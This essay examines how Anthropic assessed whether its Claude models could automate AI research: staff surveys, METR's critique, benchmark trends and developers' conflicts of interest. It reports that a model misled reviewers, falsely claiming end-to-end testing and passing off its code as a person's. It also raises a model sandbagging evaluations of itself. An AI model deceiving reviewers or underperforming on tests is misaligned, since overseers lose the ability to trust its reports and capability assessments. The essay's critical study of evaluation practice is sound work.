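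Opus 4.6 had largely reached that point. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the company's standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 that the test's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It fell short of a few thresholds. For example, it solved slightly under half of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic used those problems to check for a lower level of ability.

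The experimental scaffold also weakened step 3, because it more than doubled a result Anthropic had obtained with its usual methods. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the model's limits might come from current tools. It said it was in a "gray zone" and that it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold.

### Sixteen employees

With most of its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of making Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

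Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 out of 16.

Anthropic sought clarification only from the five people who had said the model might be able to do the job. It was reasonable to ask people about inconsistent answers, but asking only these five meant that the count of such answers could only stay the same or fall. Suppose one answer in five would change after a conversation, whatever the original answer. If Anthropic had talked to everyone, about one of the five would have become more doubtful and about two of the other eleven less doubtful, so the count would have risen slightly.

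The system card included the first answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment of the dangers from all its models, omitted them and stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. In that report, Anthropic cited the survey, its tests and a rough measure of how fast its models were improving, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

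The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey. He thought that the formal tests no longer revealed much and that people were now "relying on vibes". He still agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing precautions, and he considered every other developer's procedure worse. In the second part of his review, he wrote that the release had been correct but that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers by Opus 5.

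Mowshowitz also suggested asking, for any set of tests, whether a model that passed them all would have the ability in question. Anthropic would evidently have answered no. It had already described its tests as "early proxies" when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, so it wasn't reinterpreting them after seeing the result. But a developer that answers no needs to have another source of evidence in place before a model passes, and Anthropic's was a questionnaire.

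*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the same system card, made a similar complaint about relying on 16 people and qualitative impressions. Anthropic had also disclosed that engineers short of time used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, and the paper objected that the company offered no concrete remedy. In principle, a model could exploit such access to appear weaker than it is. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't think the risk was significant.

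### METR's review

METR, the non-profit that ran the developer trials, examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

One of METR's main objections was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result. A 40% chance is far too high for anyone who, like the safety officer in the earlier example, needs it to be below about 5%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

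The survey's wording also encouraged a particular answer. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a stricter safety level, and the crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead some employees to understate what the model could do, though it called the problem minor. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form, but METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard. METR did learn that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

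METR doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because developers in its own trial had misjudged how much AI helped them. It was especially sceptical about people estimating what better tools could get out of a model they had hardly used. Anthropic included such people because its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic recognised that people who use a model less also know less about it, and with 16 respondents it could not compare the two groups properly.

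Even a perfect survey would have left the argument incomplete. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code and running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. Abram Demski described roughly this arrangement when he said that people could supply the originality. So even if the researcher is right that a model has no research judgement, the model could still be dangerous in the way Anthropic feared.

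METR accepted the conclusion mostly for reasons outside the *Risk Report*. Its estimates of the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete suggested that the model could not automate research in any key field. The public had also been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports of anyone automating such a field with it. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how employees used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

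The lack of reports is an argument from ignorance, but a fairly good one, because many thousands of people had both the model and a strong motive to automate their research, and somebody would probably have noticed if it had worked. It is weaker evidence about what a team with unusually good scaffolding could do, particularly if the team kept its success secret. It is also an awkward defence of the release, because the evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. METR showed that the conclusion was probably true, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February.

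### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applied a revised policy with a different threshold for automated research. A model now crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

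Anthropic's threshold for automated research used to be whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and is now whether it could do the job of the whole research staff. A critic of AI who made the same change just as models approached the first standard would be accused of moving the goalposts. Anthropic has a partial defence because the change didn't free it from the duty to assess the risk from misaligned goals. That duty now comes with a separate threshold, which Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview and some earlier models have crossed, and it has published such an assessment. But a model could now replace an entry-level researcher without crossing the threshold for automated research.

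Anthropic again surveyed its staff, this time 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it asked people to clarify their answers, as they had with Opus 4.6, but it didn't ask. This was better practice than questioning only some respondents. But in predicting a fall, Anthropic assumed that the earlier follow-ups had corrected the answers rather than biased them.

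In the first answers to the two surveys, five of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 was, or might soon be, a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and five of 18 thought so of Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic regarded the newer model as a large advance. The similarity may be a coincidence, since few people responded and the questions differed slightly. Employees may also expect more of an entry-level researcher once a model takes over the simpler parts of the work. Either way, the survey isn't a sensitive measure of how much the two models differ.

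Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work. The model did "not seem close" to being able to replace them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, reached this judgement by talking to employees and watching how research progressed. Anthropic considered the judgement informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on every task clear and checkable enough to serve as a formal test.

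TsviBT makes the same argument when he says that "you can tell" current systems don't understand things, and that tests miss this because they cover only what is easy to score. Anyone who rejects his argument because he can't name a test has to reject Anthropic's too. Even if the argument is persuasive, a developer could benefit from repeating it after every new test that its model passed.

### The failures Anthropic published

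Anthropic described three episodes to convey the officer's impression. In one, an employee asked the model for a tutorial on adapting code to a different kind of chip. The employee found four factual errors, and some remained after two explicit requests to check the facts. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it mistook the target figure for the progress so far.

In another example, an employee asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently explained why it does, then explained just as confidently why it doesn't, citing an outdated passage from the documentation. The employee then told the model to test it, and a single request showed that the interface accepts them.

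The third episode is closer to a failure of scientific judgement. After making a piece of code faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It had noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as its "new best".

These examples have some of the weaknesses of Kaj Sotala's list of reasoning failures. Anthropic used Claude to search internal reports for cases that were representative and easy to share, and people then checked them. Readers can't tell how often such mistakes happen, or how often junior researchers make similar ones. But Anthropic is better placed on elicitation than most who claim that a model lacks an ability. Several full-time employees had worked on these problems for months, and the company didn't believe that more feedback or better prompting would generally solve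 them.

Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem that depends on five key insights. The model found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They said the model was poor at judging its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They had given it very little time, so the result is a lower limit on what it could do.

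### A trend that bent upward

Anthropic also checked whether its models were improving faster than before. It combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, into a single score, using a method developed at the research group Epoch AI that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. It then fitted two straight lines to its best scores over time and divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio near 1 would have been good evidence that AI wasn't yet speeding up the company's research. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Improvement appeared to have sped up, though Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

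Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused this. One was that the people responsible for the main advances said in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Other readers have to trust the researchers' own accounts of how much credit they deserve for their discoveries.

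Another reason was that any help that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the trend is little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do. That is correct, but it also means that Anthropic couldn't have used a steady trend to show that Mythos Preview doesn't accelerate research.

Anthropic's third reason was its calculation that the model had less than doubled the pace of research progress. Employees estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so progress doesn't speed up fourfold. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

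Anthropic didn't publish the calculation, but a simple formula shows what it depends on. Suppose progress speeds up by a factor of *u*<sup>*e*</sup>, where *u* is the gain in productivity and *e* measures how much progress depends on researchers' output. If *u* has to be 40 for progress to double, then *e* is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain in productivity then speeds up progress by only about 30%. But if *e* were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace of progress and the model would cross the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on employees' estimates of their own productivity and on an estimate of *e* that outsiders can't check.

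Finally, Anthropic had investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had examined only positive claims, which biased the result. Rechecking only the evidence for an ability nearly always leaves less of that evidence. Anthropic had also examined only positive claims in the Opus 4.6 survey.

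Together, these arguments make it fairly likely that Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's research staff. They are less convincing as evidence that it could not dramatically speed up research in some other way. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Later models

Anthropic's conclusions then became firmer. Its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, placed the model "well below" the company's human engineers in AI research and development. Anthropic said the model's capabilities were on the expected trend and that METR's testing was consistent with this conclusion. It again published sample failures. In one, the model falsely said it had tested its work end to end. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

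Both are worrying, but they are evidence of different things. The first suggests that the model is careless or unreliable, which would make it a poor replacement for a researcher. The second is more a failure of honesty than of ability. A model that deceives its reviewers may be unfit to work unsupervised, but that is little evidence that it lacks the skill to do research.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic described the model's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, and said that the company sometimes omits the more laborious investigations for models that don't push the limits of capability. In May, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 had also described that model as not advancing those limits.

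Such comparisons are often reasonable and save effort, because a company that has shown one model can't do a job doesn't need to start over for a weaker one. But any mistake about the first model carries over to the second. Models with similar overall ability can also differ in the one ability that matters, and Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on some evaluations.

Anthropic sounded more certain as its models improved, partly because the threshold was higher. A model can be close to replacing an entry-level researcher and still be far from replacing the whole staff. Independent evidence also tends to support Anthropic's view. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions, the questions' original authors found that it did the engineering well but chose its research directions badly. The study covered only two questions, but it evaluated complete research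 papers, and the researchers had no stake in Anthropic's release decisions.

### When the claimant has something to gain

Anthropic and the researcher both say, from long experience of working with a model, that it lacks research judgement or something close to it, and neither has a benchmark to prove it. Their claims differ in what they allow each of them to do and in who suffers if they are wrong.

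The claim that models lack this ability makes the researcher more cautious but allows Anthropic to be less cautious. If the claim is wrong, she has chosen her own projects when a model could have chosen them for her, while Anthropic has released or used a dangerous model without the precautions its policy requires.

Anthropic also benefits if people believe its claim. That is a reason to give the claim less weight, because a claimant who benefits from reporting a gap may report one whether or not it exists. Suppose a disinterested observer would report a gap in 80% of the cases where there is one and 10% of the cases where there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her report raises the probability of a gap from 50% to 89%. If an interested claimant would report a gap in 90% and 60% of those cases respectively, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%. The claimant could produce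 this difference without lying, through small choices about whom to survey, how to word the questions and which answers to follow up.

The researcher also has an interest, and Anthropic has interests on both sides, because a company that sells AI also profits from being known for building the most capable models. Anthropic published the five inconvenient answers and its own doubts, which a company trying only to reassure people would probably have left out. An interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show the claim is false.

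A developer's interest also affects how much proof it considers enough. The safety officer's threshold of 4.8% came from weighing a harm of 100 against precautions that cost 5. Suppose the developer pays for all the precautions but would bear only a fifth of the harm, with the public bearing the rest. It would then count the harm as 20 and drop the precautions at any probability below 5/25, or 20%. Even an honest developer could therefore set too low a standard of proof, which is a good reason for someone else to set it.

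When a developer wants to drop a precaution because a model lacks an ability, it should therefore bear the burden of persuasion, and to a high standard. People who doubt the developer's claim need only point out that the evidence leaves too large a chance that the model has the ability, as METR did with the "<50%" answer; they don't have to show that it does. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the researcher could keep choosing her own projects, and Anthropic would have to keep taking precautions.

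A developer can also avoid having to prove that a model lacks an ability by acting as though the model had it. Anthropic partly did this with Opus 4.6. The company already met the required security standard, and it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying with its policy would not depend on a subjective judgement of the model's abilities. This made the 16-person survey less important to the release than critics sometimes implied. But the survey's weakness still mattered, because the *Risk Report* relied on the model's limitations when it called the risk from automated research very low.

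If a developer relies on the claim that its model lacks an ability, outsiders need to be able to examine the evidence. METR saw material that Anthropic had not published, including the survey questions, and without it readers would not have known how little the lowest answer ruled out. However, METR was not fully independent, because this pilot arrangement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it. METR wants future agreements to let a developer redact sensitive details but not block a review.

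METR also recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and a record of how long each person had used the model and with what access, which would make a survey harder to bias, even unintentionally. Anthropic could add a rule that it follows up either everyone's answers or nobody's. It could also have outside supervisors compare a month of the model's work with a month of a new employee's without knowing which is which. That would take longer than a questionnaire, but a developer that says its model can't do an entry-level job already has the model and the entry-level employees needed for the comparison.
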